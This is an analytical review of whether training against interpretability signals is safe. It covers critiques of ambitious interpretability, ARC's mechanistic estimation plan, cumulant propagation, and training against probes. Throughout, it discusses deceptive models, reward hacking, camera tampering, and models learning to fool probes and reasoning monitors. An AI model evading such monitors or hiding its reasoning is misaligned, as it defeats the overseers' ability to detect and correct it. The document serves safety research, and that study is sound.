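Mowshowitz's rule is therefore good advice for anyone with a fallible test, though it only slows the test's loss of reliability. The reply that discarding models also makes the test less reliable applies to every fallible signal, so it holds whether or not complete accounts are attainable. A developer with complete accounts would have no test to preserve, since the account of each new model would be as trustworthy as the last. Even a perfect held-out test would only show the developer that there is a problem. As Yudkowsky points out in MIRI's list, knowing that a system of moderate ability is planning to kill people doesn't give anyone a way to build a more powerful one that isn't.

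### Why one question can require the whole model

The commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* who raised the problem of hidden structure also doubts that an auditor needs only reliable answers to a few important questions, because being certain of even one answer would require understanding the model in full detail.

The valve network illustrates the objection. Suppose an auditor who understands unit A perfectly is asked whether the valve opens when exactly nine sensors read 1. Unit A outputs zero for every such string, so the auditor will answer no. That answer is wrong because of unit B, which is independent of A, so the auditor could not discover the mistake by studying A for longer.

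The commenter then considers whether researchers could settle for good heuristic arguments, which fall short of proof but are still much more robust than the alternatives. The commenter was once more optimistic about this, but now thinks that self-repair and negative heads make it hard in practice as well as in theory. In self-repair, other components compensate when researchers ablate one. Negative heads are attention heads that push against the answer the rest of the model is producing.

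Ablation experiments can mislead. In an invented example, head P adds 3 to the score of the right answer. A negative head subtracts a third of whatever P adds, and a backup head adds 1.5, but only when P is inactive. The intact model gives the right answer a score of 3 − 1 = 2. If researchers ablate P, the negative head has nothing to subtract and the backup head switches on, so the score is 1.5. The score drops by only 0.5, so P appears to contribute a sixth of what it adds. To interpret the result correctly, the researchers would already have to know about the other two heads.

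One possible answer is that an auditor can sometimes *bound* the effect of a part without understanding it. The positive weights of unit B add up to 9, so it can never output more than 9 − 8.5 = 0.5. If its multiplier were 0.5 instead of 10, B could contribute at most 0.25, too little to open the valve by itself. The auditor could then answer the question about nine sensors from A alone, without finding out which string B responds to.

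This requires less than a complete account, but the auditor still needs a bound on every part they haven't explained. In deep networks such bounds can quickly become useless. If each of 50 layers could amplify a disturbance by up to 1.5 times, the worst case would be amplification by about 640 million times, even if nothing close to that ever happened. So the objection is probably right about current models, at least if the answer has to be perfect. The commenter still likes most of the research called ambitious interpretability and wants it to continue alongside other work, but objects to arguments for it that depend on something probably impossible.

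### Nanda's doubts, and running only what researchers understand

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability could realistically lead to highly reliable safeguards. The usual argument is that a deceptive model can easily produce whatever outputs people want to see, but can't fake its internal processing nearly as easily. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) called this argument an "isolated demand for rigor" because it holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. He was responding in part to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which called for more interpretability research on the grounds that nobody knows precisely why generative AI systems make the choices they do.

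Nanda lists deliberate obfuscation last among his reasons, most of which would apply even if no model ever hid anything and no developer trained against an audit. Models spread concepts across many neurons, and the tools for separating them make errors and miss things. Researchers have no ground truth to compare their explanations with. Models also seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of messy heuristics and special cases. Nanda guesses that important capabilities such as deception belong to the clean part, but says he can't be sure.

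He also questions how an auditor could prove that a model has no deception circuit. An auditor who doesn't find one may have missed it, and it isn't clear whether ruling it out would require understanding 90 per cent of the model, or 99, or 99.99. He is therefore more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it isn't. He tentatively suggests that a highly reliable safeguard would have about a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe.

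These are mainly doubts about whether researchers can satisfy the second premise of the four-step argument. Selection pressure makes these doubts more serious because it favours models whose harmful mechanisms lie in whatever the account leaves out.

One commenter on the essay suggested that researchers who understand 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, including any deception circuit it contains. This resembles Filan's earlier suggestion of deploying a network rebuilt from its own pseudocode. I find it the most interesting reply to Nanda because a gap in understanding would make the rebuilt model less capable rather than unsafe, and developers can measure capability with ordinary tests.

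Other commenters objected that existing explanations cover far less than 99.9 per cent of even the tiny parts they address, and that a reconstruction can include things nobody has understood. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features, and then try to label each feature. Suppose one feature is labelled "French text". If its value is 0.731 on some French inputs and 0.732 on others, and a later layer responds to the difference, the feature carries information that its label doesn't describe. The rebuilt model would keep that information, and possibly a harmful mechanism that depends on it.

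Running only the understood part would therefore work if "understood" meant that the explanation specified everything the part does, including exact values. This would again be a complete explanation, but of a new and possibly simpler model instead of the original. It could be much easier to achieve, depending on how much capability developers were willing to lose.

Nanda later became more pessimistic about the original goal. Introducing an interview with him, Robert Wiblin reported that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes its team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems, with progress measured on proxy tasks. These judgements deserve weight because they come from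 people who have tried, although Nanda had low confidence in forecasting the field's limits and said he couldn't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve. He also defended experiments on training with model internals in 2026, so he does not accept Mowshowitz's rule as a ban on research.

### An account too long for one person

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that there may be no explanation of an advanced model short enough for a person to keep in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep in mind perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. The explanation would therefore have to compress the model by a factor of more than a billion. If that were possible, they argue, developers could probably have built a far simpler model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural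 networks, who similarly said that if simple rules could recognise pedestrians in images, someone would have solved the problem ages ago.

They accept that researchers can compress a model considerably by picking out its main features. But much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases where no simple rule gives the right answer. Compression loses those cases first, and risks often arise in them. The valve network account that ignores the bad string is an extreme example, because it loses only the fault.

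The argument about edge cases seems right to me, and it means a complete account of a large model would have to be very long. The one-paragraph limit is less convincing. Nobody can keep all of a large operating system in mind, but teams of programmers still work on one, and an account of a model could have many readers too.

Suppose an account ran to a terabyte of text. At 6 bytes per word, 250 words per minute and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need about 5,600 years to read it. A staff of 5,600 could read it in a year, which would be expensive but not absurd for a sufficiently important model. But harmful behaviour may depend on how something in one reader's share interacts with something in another's. There are nearly 16 million pairs of readers, and some interactions would involve more than two shares.

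AI systems could do much of the reading, and they may be well suited to checking how distant parts of an account interact. But Nanda counts their work as another source of error. If developers also train a model until an AI reader approves of it, that reader becomes a new R in R(T(w)), and training can exploit its mistakes as it could any other reader's.

Machine-checked proofs offer a partial solution. A proof can be too long for anyone to read, but a small program can check each step against fixed rules, so people only have to understand the statement of the theorem and trust the checker. If readers of any kind could prove that no input makes a model behave harmfully, neither the length of the proof nor the trustworthiness of whoever found it would matter. Someone would still have to define harm exactly enough for a theorem, and the proof would have to cover every part of the model. Readers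 can check only what an account includes, so having more or better readers is another reply that succeeds only if completeness is attainable.

Hendrycks and Hiscott draw a different conclusion from the size of models. They recommend representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses those patterns, for example to make a model more honest. This does not require a complete account of how the model works. But if developers train a model until its pattern for dishonesty is no longer active, they are optimizing against an interpreted thought, which Yudkowsky warned about.

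## The proposal to train on estimates derived from the weights instead of human understanding

Many of the doubts about complete accounts concern the people reading them, who can't keep a terabyte of text in mind and miss bugs even in programs they wrote themselves. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a mainly theoretical research organisation, wants to replace these readers with an algorithm. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman and colleagues accept that an explanation of a neural network could be as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to a person. The algorithm would use the explanation to estimate a single quantity, such as the probability that the model does something catastrophic.

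Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, describes the whole plan in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), though he speaks only for himself. It has four steps:

1. While a model trains, another program watches for new structure in the weights.
2. That program turns the structure into *advice*, a formal description that an estimator can use.
3. The estimator takes the weights, the advice and a description of the inputs the model will face, and estimates the probability of catastrophic behaviour.
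4. Further training changes the weights to lower this estimate, until it is acceptably small.

The fourth step breaks Mowshowitz's rule, because it trains the model on the result of analysing its internals. Training can exploit an estimator's mistakes just as it can exploit a human reader's, so ARC needs an estimator that stays accurate on whatever models this training produces. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, considers the plan quite similar to ambitious interpretability research that aims for solutions "strong enough that you could train against them", but significantly more likely to succeed.

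Like a complete account, ARC's plan has to deal with all inputs, not just those somebody tested. But it produces an average over those inputs, whereas a complete account would be correct on each one. An estimate of one in a trillion would probably satisfy a developer, but it does not rule out a bad input. The estimate can also be wrong, because it is not a strict proof.

### A failure that sampling almost never shows

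Suppose that a small model receives 25 inputs, each an independent draw from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). It multiplies each input by 0.2, adds up the results, and fails if the total Z exceeds 5. A sum of independent normal variables is also normal, and its variance here is 25 × 0.2² = 1. So Z is itself a standard normal variable, and

P(Z > 5) = ½ erfc(5/√2) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁷

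where erfc is a standard function that any statistics package can evaluate. The model fails about 2.9 times in 10 million.

A tester who runs 10,000 random inputs has a 0.29 per cent chance of seeing even one failure, so the tester's estimate will almost always be zero. If a failure turns up, the estimate will be at least 1 in 10,000, which is about 350 times too high. Getting the typical error down to 10 per cent would take about 350 million samples.

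A developer can also use the formula to see how to improve the model. If the weights fall from 0.2 to 0.18, the standard deviation of Z falls to 0.9 and the failure probability falls to about 1.4 in 100 million, roughly 20 times lower. In 10,000 samples, the developer would very likely see no failures before or after the change.

The same approach works on the valve network, whose faulty unit B received a gradient of exactly zero from the test strings. An estimator can determine from the weights that B is positive only when all 20 bits match the bad string, which has probability 1/2²⁰ if the bits are independent and evenly split. When they match, B outputs 0.5, and the network multiplies this by 10. The unwanted signal therefore averages 10 × 0.5/2²⁰ over all strings, and its gradient with respect to the multiplier is 0.5/2²⁰, or about 4.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is tiny but not zero. If the developer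 weights the unwanted signal a million times as heavily as ordinary errors, the gradient is about 0.48, and training will reduce the multiplier even if nobody has found the bad string.

The bell-curve formula gives the right answer only because the weights and the inputs guarantee that Z is normal. Suppose the model also had a mechanism that forced the total above 5 on one input in a million. The true failure probability would be about 1.3 in a million, four and a half times what the formula gives. A tester who drew 10,000 samples, saw that they looked normal and applied the formula would underestimate the risk, because there is a 99% chance that none of the samples would trigger the mechanism.

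### What makes an estimate mechanistic

ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if, as Winer puts it, it never relies on the assumption that unobserved behaviour looks like observed behaviour. This rule applies to the model, its components and anything else computed from the model. For example, if two neurons are active together on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimate can't use that to infer that they are correlated in general.

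Neyman and colleagues describe an estimator that starts from a simple argument that a model's average output is 0, then runs the model on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling-based estimator would return 1, but a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because only those 100 outputs are known and there is no reason yet to think that the other inputs resemble the ones tested.

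This would be a strange way to conduct an opinion poll, but people answering a poll usually haven't been selected for giving reassuring answers, whereas a deceptive model has learned to behave well on inputs that look like tests. ARC also does not want the estimator to keep returning nearly zero for a model that always outputs 1. It expects every such model to have a short explanation of why it always outputs 1, and the estimator can return 1 once it has that explanation.

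Winer's own example is about whole numbers. What fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats? For instance, 10 = 2 × 5 has two prime factors and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and let

S = (1/2³⁰) Σ λ(i)

where the sum runs over all the numbers from 1 to 2³⁰. The fraction is then (1 + S)/2.

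Suppose someone checks 10,000 of these numbers at random and finds 5,100 even cases and 4,900 odd ones, so the λ values add up to 200. Sampling divides this sum by the number of cases checked, which gives S = 200/10,000 = 0.02 and a fraction of 51 per cent. The mechanistic estimator assumes that λ is +1 about half the time and that its value at one number gives no information about its value at another. It therefore estimates λ as zero for every unchecked number and divides the same 200 by 2³⁰, which gives S ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ and a fraction of 50.00001 per cent.

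If the two assumptions hold, the mechanistic answer is far more accurate than sampling. A sum of 2³⁰ independent values of ±1 is typically about 2¹⁵ in size, so the true S should be within roughly 3 × 10⁻⁵ of zero. The typical error with 10,000 samples is 0.01, more than 300 times as large. Matching the mechanistic answer would take about 2³⁰ samples, as many as there are numbers.

Winer points out that choosing the 10,000 numbers at random does not break the rule. An estimator may randomly select which cases to examine, as long as it doesn't treat the unexamined cases as similar to the examined ones.

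He also warns that this sort of estimator could perform terribly. Mathematicians have proved the assumption about the average of λ, but not the one about independence. ARC claims that whenever such an assumption fails badly, there is a structural reason, and that the estimator will do well once someone supplies that reason as advice. Winer calls this the No-Coincidence Principle. Christiano defends it by arguing that researchers in mathematics and physics have eventually explained essentially every surprising result of a computational experiment. It is harder to be confident that the principle holds for neural networks, because nobody can yet predict how often a large language model will solve a set of maths problems without running it.

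### The matching sampling principle

ARC judges an estimator by comparing it with sampling. The average of a model's outputs on N random inputs has an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well in about the same time.

In a first version of the principle, M is an architecture and θ its weights. For every M there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is advice π, at most about as long as θ itself, such that

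(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)]

for every tolerance ε > 0. G must be mechanistic, and it may take about as long as running the model 1/ε² times, so 1/ε² corresponds to the number of samples.

This version has a loophole, because the advice could contain the answer. Neyman and colleagues close it by giving the model a second input c, the context, and requiring the estimator to do well on average over random contexts. If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ averages to estimate, and the advice is too short to list them all.

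An example shows why the principle might be true. Suppose that a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple argument gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. A mechanistic estimator would need an explanation for it, and Neyman and colleagues consider two. Several gates might reuse the same inputs, which would make their outputs correlated, and the advice could describe the correlation. Or only the first 10 bits might affect the output, and the circuit might by chance output 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. The advice could then identify those bits, and the estimator could check the combinations. If it had time for only 512, it would assume that the rest split evenly between 0 and 1, and it would still do slightly better than sampling.

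However, matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough to catch a rare catastrophe. If a catastrophe has probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). An estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of p², which satisfies the bound whenever p/(1 − p) ≤ ε², meaning that p is less than about one divided by the number of samples. For the failure with probability 2.9 in 10 million and a budget of 10,000 samples, an estimator could return zero and still comply with the principle.

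ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling on all networks to easily beat sampling on trained ones, because trained networks contain much more structure to exploit. The principle does not guarantee this. The case for safety depends on it, but there is little evidence for it so far from trained networks.

### Cumulant propagation through one layer

The best-developed mechanistic estimator is for randomly initialised networks, before any training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit in one layer feeds into every unit in the next. The inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the task is to estimate the average output of a particular network from its weights, without running it on any input.

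Their method, *cumulant propagation*, passes a single summary of all the inputs through the network. The summary is made of *cumulants*, statistics that describe a distribution in increasing detail. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, where a covariance measures how much two variables move together. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a normal distribution (the bell curve), so they measure how far a distribution departs from normal, for example by being lopsided.

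For a layer with two inputs x₁ and x₂, suppose the weights are such that

z₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂
z₂ = −0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂

and the layer then replaces negative values with zero, giving outputs a₁ and a₂. The version of the algorithm that tracks cumulants up to second order works as follows.

It starts with inputs that have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0. Algebra then gives the exact values of these statistics after multiplication by the weights. The means of z₁ and z₂ are 0, each variance is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and the covariance is −0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.28.

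Replacing negative values with zero is harder to handle. The algorithm treats z₁ and z₂ as normal, which is true in the first layer and approximate later. For a standard normal variable, the mean after this step is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, and the variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. For the covariance, the algorithm multiplies the old value by the probability that z₁ is positive and by the same probability for z₂, which gives 0.28 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.070. The exact answer is about 0.076, so there is already a small but noticeable error.

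If a unit in the next layer adds a₁ and a₂, its mean is 0.399 + 0.399 ≈ 0.80, and its variance is 0.341 + 0.341 + 2 × 0.070 ≈ 0.82. The algorithm treats this sum as normal. A normal variable with this mean and variance is negative about 19 per cent of the time, but the sum can't be negative because a₁ and a₂ never are. Tracking third-order cumulants corrects some of this error. The error is also smaller in wider networks, because the sum of hundreds of weakly related terms has a distribution much closer to normal.

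The algorithm repeats these steps for each layer, then returns the means. If K is the highest order it tracks and n is the width of the network, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. To achieve this, Wu and colleagues had to calculate the variance of each unit separately from the covariances between different units. The covariances shrink as the network widens, so a rough formula for them adds less and less error, but the variances do not shrink. When the researchers removed this refinement and a related one, the error stopped shrinking with width.

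### Results on random networks

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a network of fixed depth and width n, their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach the same error, so the algorithm's advantage grows with width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and sufficiently small ε.

They also tested the method on networks of width 256 that replace negative values with zero, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the right answers. For the same amount of arithmetic, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight hidden layers, the method began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. The researchers conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where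 L is the number of hidden layers. Under that formula, doubling the depth at K = 3 multiplies the bound by eight. The current code is also slow for the amount of arithmetic it does, so sampling often still does better when the two are compared by running time.

To test estimates of rare outputs, the researchers changed the last step so that each network outputs 1 when a value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. They gave cumulant propagation about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, a number that makes sampling nearly useless for probabilities much below 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30 per cent at probabilities 100 times lower than that, or about 1.8 in a million. It remained the best method until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower, and below that no method was much better than guessing zero.

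One alternative was to estimate the value's mean and variance by sampling and then apply the bell-curve formula, as the tester did in the example with Z. This beat plain sampling at low probabilities but did worse than cumulant propagation, mostly because it ignored cumulants of third and higher order. These results are the most directly relevant to safety, but the networks are random, and their rare outputs come from the tail of a fairly regular distribution rather than from a trigger created by training.

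Methods of this kind did less well in the Alignment Research Center's earlier work on language models. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compared extrapolation from a model's activations with importance sampling, which favours inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for that bias. Both beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did better. However, importance sampling needs to find some inputs that produce the rare output, which may be intractably hard. According to *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk on the project, the team has since moved to theoretical work on simpler models.

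Wu and colleagues also tried training on an estimate. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, once on sampled inputs in the ordinary way and once by gradient descent on the estimate from cumulant propagation. Training on the estimate worked, but slightly less efficiently. The researchers suggest that this may be because the two methods make different kinds of error. Estimates from samples are noisy but right on average, so the noise can cancel out over many steps, while cumulant propagation has no noise but is consistently off in some direction.

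This is a mild result in a tiny imitation task, but selection pressure can exploit consistent errors. The guarantee for cumulant propagation also holds only on average over random weights, and each training step makes the weights less random.

### Why the pieces must not be able to conspire

Winer describes the mechanistic approach as taking "a big, terrifying object" and breaking it into pieces that can't conspire against the person analysing it. Breaking a model into simple pieces is not enough, because components that are harmless individually can still produce deception together. Neel Nanda gives a fanciful example in the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active alongside one that represents socks.

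A calculation from Neyman and colleagues shows how far off an estimate can be when it wrongly assumes that events are independent. Suppose a detector classifies an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Testing the conditions separately takes about 3 million samples, while sampling the catastrophe directly takes roughly 10¹⁸. But if the same hidden phrase in the input triggers all three, the probability is 10⁻⁶, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion.

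Training can create such a link. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each independently true on 1 input in 100, so it happens on 1 input in a million. Training then changes the model so that each condition is true on only 1 input in 1,000, but always on the same inputs. An estimate that still multiplies the three probabilities falls from one in a million to one in a billion, while the true probability rises to 1 in 1,000. Training has Goodharted the estimate, even though the estimator never sampled the model's final output.

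ARC's algorithms are therefore meant to write an estimate as a combination of simple terms that are *subjectively* uncorrelated. A subjective probability here is the best guess of a clever gambler with limited computing power. The gambler would give the trillionth digit of π a 50 per cent chance of being even, although the digit is fixed, and would see no connection between that digit and an election. If two terms turn out to be connected, the advice has to include the connection.

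### Why the program watches training

The advice could in principle come from analysing the finished model. ARC wants to build it up during training instead, because cryptography suggests that finished weights can be made impossible to analyse efficiently. If so, a model could have a short and accurate explanation that no one is able to find in its weights. Anyone who hopes to recover a complete mechanistic account from a finished model faces the same limit.

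The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes to get around this by recording each new piece of structure as training adds it. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the idea to a proof by induction. The base case is a random network, where an estimator needs no recorded structure, or "advice". The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the advice after every change to the weights, so that if the estimate was accurate before the change, it stays accurate afterward. If training linked the three conditions in the previous example, the update would add that link to the advice.

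Winer gives another reason for this approach. A model might learn a scientific fact that no human knows and use it in a harmful plan, and a human reading the finished account might not recognise the danger. If every fact the model learns also goes into the advice, the estimator has the same facts and can take the plan into account.

Neyman and colleagues formalise the idea in a version of the principle they call "train and explain", under which every training algorithm should have an explaining algorithm that takes roughly as long, uses the same random choices and produces adequate advice. If explaining took exactly as long as training, developers would pay twice as much for computation, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding catastrophe.

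This version is also relevant when developers discard models. A training procedure might try many random settings of the weights and keep one whose average output is unusually high by chance. Nothing in the final weights explains the result, so advice based on them alone would miss it. An explaining algorithm with access to the search could include in the advice that the procedure had selected an extreme case. The estimator would have to rely on this claim without checking it, because there may be no short way to verify it. Likewise, if a developer discards 9,999 models before one passes an audit, the explaining algorithm would need access to the whole search, not just the training run of the final model.

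In theory, then, ARC's approach could work under selection pressure, because the estimator's input includes information about the selection itself. An outside auditor would therefore need the training record as well as the final weights, and would have to trust that the record was complete.

### What ARC says is missing

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and Winer acknowledges that his readers will not come away with a complete sense of the concept. A loose definition may be enough to guide research, because ARC's researchers have strong opinions on what counts as mechanistic. The lack of a precise definition is a more serious problem for training, because the proposal works only if the estimator does not rely on observed behaviour.

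Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights is not yet fully solved, even for random networks. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that its methods "break down as the depth grows" and offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better ones. The warm-up round uses networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls the same task for trained networks "remarkably hard".

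The biggest gap is in handling learned structure. In a random network, low-order departures from a bell curve usually matter most, and the algorithm can safely drop the rest. In a trained network, a particular high-order cumulant may matter a lot, and the advice would have to identify it. Neyman and colleagues reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and only the final set of weights trained. Yet in June 2026 Winer wrote that ARC did not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type" that it fully understood, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC's AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained models, still contains some that nobody has explained.

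The proposal depends on two assumptions. Christiano thinks the first, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, is very likely true. He puts the chance of the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, at less than 50-50. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

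Another difficulty is that the weights don't show how often the model will receive each kind of input. How often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, for example, has to be measured. ARC would allow the estimator to learn about the inputs from samples, as long as it analyses the model mechanistically. If the inputs follow a bell curve with a known variance and an unknown mean, the estimator could use samples to estimate the mean and then calculate the model's average output over the whole curve. Winer justifies treating inputs differently from weights on the grounds that training has optimised the weights to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nothing has optimised nature in this way. He makes an exception for data that someone has deliberately poisoned. But if the description of the inputs gives a dangerous input far too low a probability, the estimated risk will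 be too low, however accurately the estimator analyses the model.

ARC also lacks a mathematical function that scores what a model does, which it needs as a target to align models to. Winer calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. If ARC used an imperfect catastrophe detector as the target, the original problem would return, because the model could learn to fool the detector.

If researchers understood why a model gets good scores in training, *mechanistic anomaly detection* might let them check whether a good score on a new input has the same cause. Suppose a model looks after a building and is scored using footage from security cameras. In training, the cameras show no problems because there are none. If the model later tampers with the cameras, its score is just as good, but the explanation of the training scores no longer accounts for it, so the detector would flag it.

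It is hard to define "the same cause" precisely enough. A new camera or an unfamiliar room also changes how the score comes about, and a detector that raised an alarm every time would be useless. Winer thinks a working method would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend). But nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He can't say how it would work and suspects nobody else at ARC can either, so work on it is mostly on hold while ARC first tries to explain why models get good scores.

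## The view that partial signals suffice when the real fix is the easier one

ARC's estimator, like a complete account, would have to stay accurate however hard a developer trained against it. Some researchers think a much less robust signal is enough. They accept that a model could learn to game such a signal, but argue that if dropping the bad behaviour is easier, training would do that first, and the score would fall because the behaviour had changed.

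The earlier toy model of training against a detector includes a case like this, in which training removed all the harmful thinking even though the detector ended up weaker than it started.

### The path of least resistance

Neel Nanda argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026) that any intervention during training creates pressure to break it, but that gradient descent generally takes the easiest path. If a model can do well on a task only by defeating the intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. If the model could also do well by behaving as the developers want, the intervention only has to be robust enough that gradient descent favours that behaviour over breaking the intervention, which Nanda calls a much lower bar.

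Suppose a model earns 10 points by cheating and 9 by solving a task honestly, and a probe deducts 3 points whenever it detects cheating. Suppose also that the changes needed to defeat the probe would make the model's answers worse and lower its score by 2 points. Detected cheating then earns 7, undetected cheating 8 and honest work 9, so training should favour honest work. If the task were harder and honest work earned only 6, the same probe would fail because even detected cheating would earn more.

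Nanda expects these techniques to work best when they shape what a model generalises from its training data. In *emergent misalignment*, for example, a model trained on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. The model can learn the narrow task without the wider misbehaviour, so blocking that misbehaviour doesn't stop it from fitting the data. Casademunt, Nanda and colleagues tried this in 2025 with *concept ablation fine-tuning*, which during training ablates the directions in a model's activations that represent unwanted concepts. Nanda says the method "seems to somewhat work".

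*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) says that concept ablation offers a better trade-off than the paper's own remedy, stopping training early, but needs new interpretability work for every model. The paper's early-stopping results also fit Nanda's argument. On average, models had done 93 per cent of their learning on the narrow task before any wider misalignment appeared, so the alternative that developers wanted was easy to reach.

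The interpretability company Goodfire has built a research programme, *intentional design*, on a similar principle, "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the method gradient descent uses to compute gradients). Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a model that trains on maths answers written in pirate speech and learns both to do maths better and to talk like a pirate. Goodfire wants to separate these changes inside each gradient and keep only the maths. Deleting the pirate part of the gradient doesn't work, because the data still reward pirate speech and the model finds another way to learn it. The company says other algorithms can select what to keep, and that developers can make useful progress without a complete mechanistic understanding of the model.

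### Frozen probes and refitted probes

A developer who trains against a probe can keep it fixed (*frozen*) or periodically refit it to the model's current activations. Nanda is more worried about refitting, although it sounds safer because a frozen probe may stop tracking the behaviour as the model changes. He agrees that refitting would probably make the technique more effective.

His reason is that the developer will still need working interpretability tools after training. If a model has learned to satisfy one frozen probe, researchers can probably fit a new probe to the finished model. But if they refit the probe every 100 steps during training, training favours models in which no probe of that kind works, and other interpretability tools might stop working too.

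A commenter on the post objected that if a model's activations have shifted once in a way that a new probe can follow, they will probably shift in the same way again, so each refit carries roughly the same risk as the original decision to use a probe. Nanda replied that repeated refitting puts much more optimization pressure on "the property of being probeable". Even if the commenter is right about the risk of each refit, the risks add up. If each refit had a 2 per cent chance of ending the ability to probe, the chance of losing it over 50 refits would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent.

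The evidence on refitting is still limited. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares frozen probes with probes that researchers refit or replace as the model changes. Its probe-guided training reduced harmful answers more than two established methods did at a similar level of usefulness, and it needed fewer training examples. But Nanda's concern is what other tools can still detect after such training, and better behaviour doesn't show that.

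### The argument from variation

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a March 2026 post, gives another reason for optimism. It considers reinforcement learning in which the probe's score is part of the reward. If the model produces 32 outputs and the probe flags 16 as reward hacking, training makes the other 16 more likely.

According to the post, very few of those 16 passed only because the probe failed, since the probe was accurate to begin with. Almost everything that training reinforces is therefore good behaviour. More generally, if real differences in behaviour cause 99 per cent of the variation in the score and probe failures cause 1 per cent, and both are about equally easy to learn, training will change the behaviour much faster than it makes the probe less accurate.

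Suppose the probe flags 16 of 32 outputs. All 16 are hacks, and so is 1 of the 16 unflagged outputs. At the start, then, 17 of the 32 outputs, or 53 per cent, are hacks. If training eliminates the flagged kind and reinforces everything else equally, 1 in 16 outputs, or about 6 per cent, will be hacks at the end. That is a large improvement, although the probe misses every hack that remains.

But "equally" is a strong assumption, because an undetected hack may earn full marks every time while honest attempts often fail. Suppose each round of training multiplies the weight of honest outputs by 1.1 and the weight of undetected hacks by 1.3. The honest outputs start with a lead of 15 to 1, but the undetected hacks overtake them after 17 rounds.

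According to the post, however, putting the probe's score in the loss and letting the gradient pass through the probe will probably fail. The gradient then gives the exact effect of each weight on the score, and lowering the score directly is much easier than rebuilding the large circuits behind reward hacking.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) proves that in standard reinforcement learning no part of the gradient passes through the probe, according to *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 literature review. Penalizing an output that the probe flags makes that output less likely, but it doesn't directly teach the model to produce the same output with different activations. The review adds that this doesn't guarantee the model won't learn to fool the probe, since models have learned to fool monitors that read their written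 reasoning, and no gradient passed through those monitors either.

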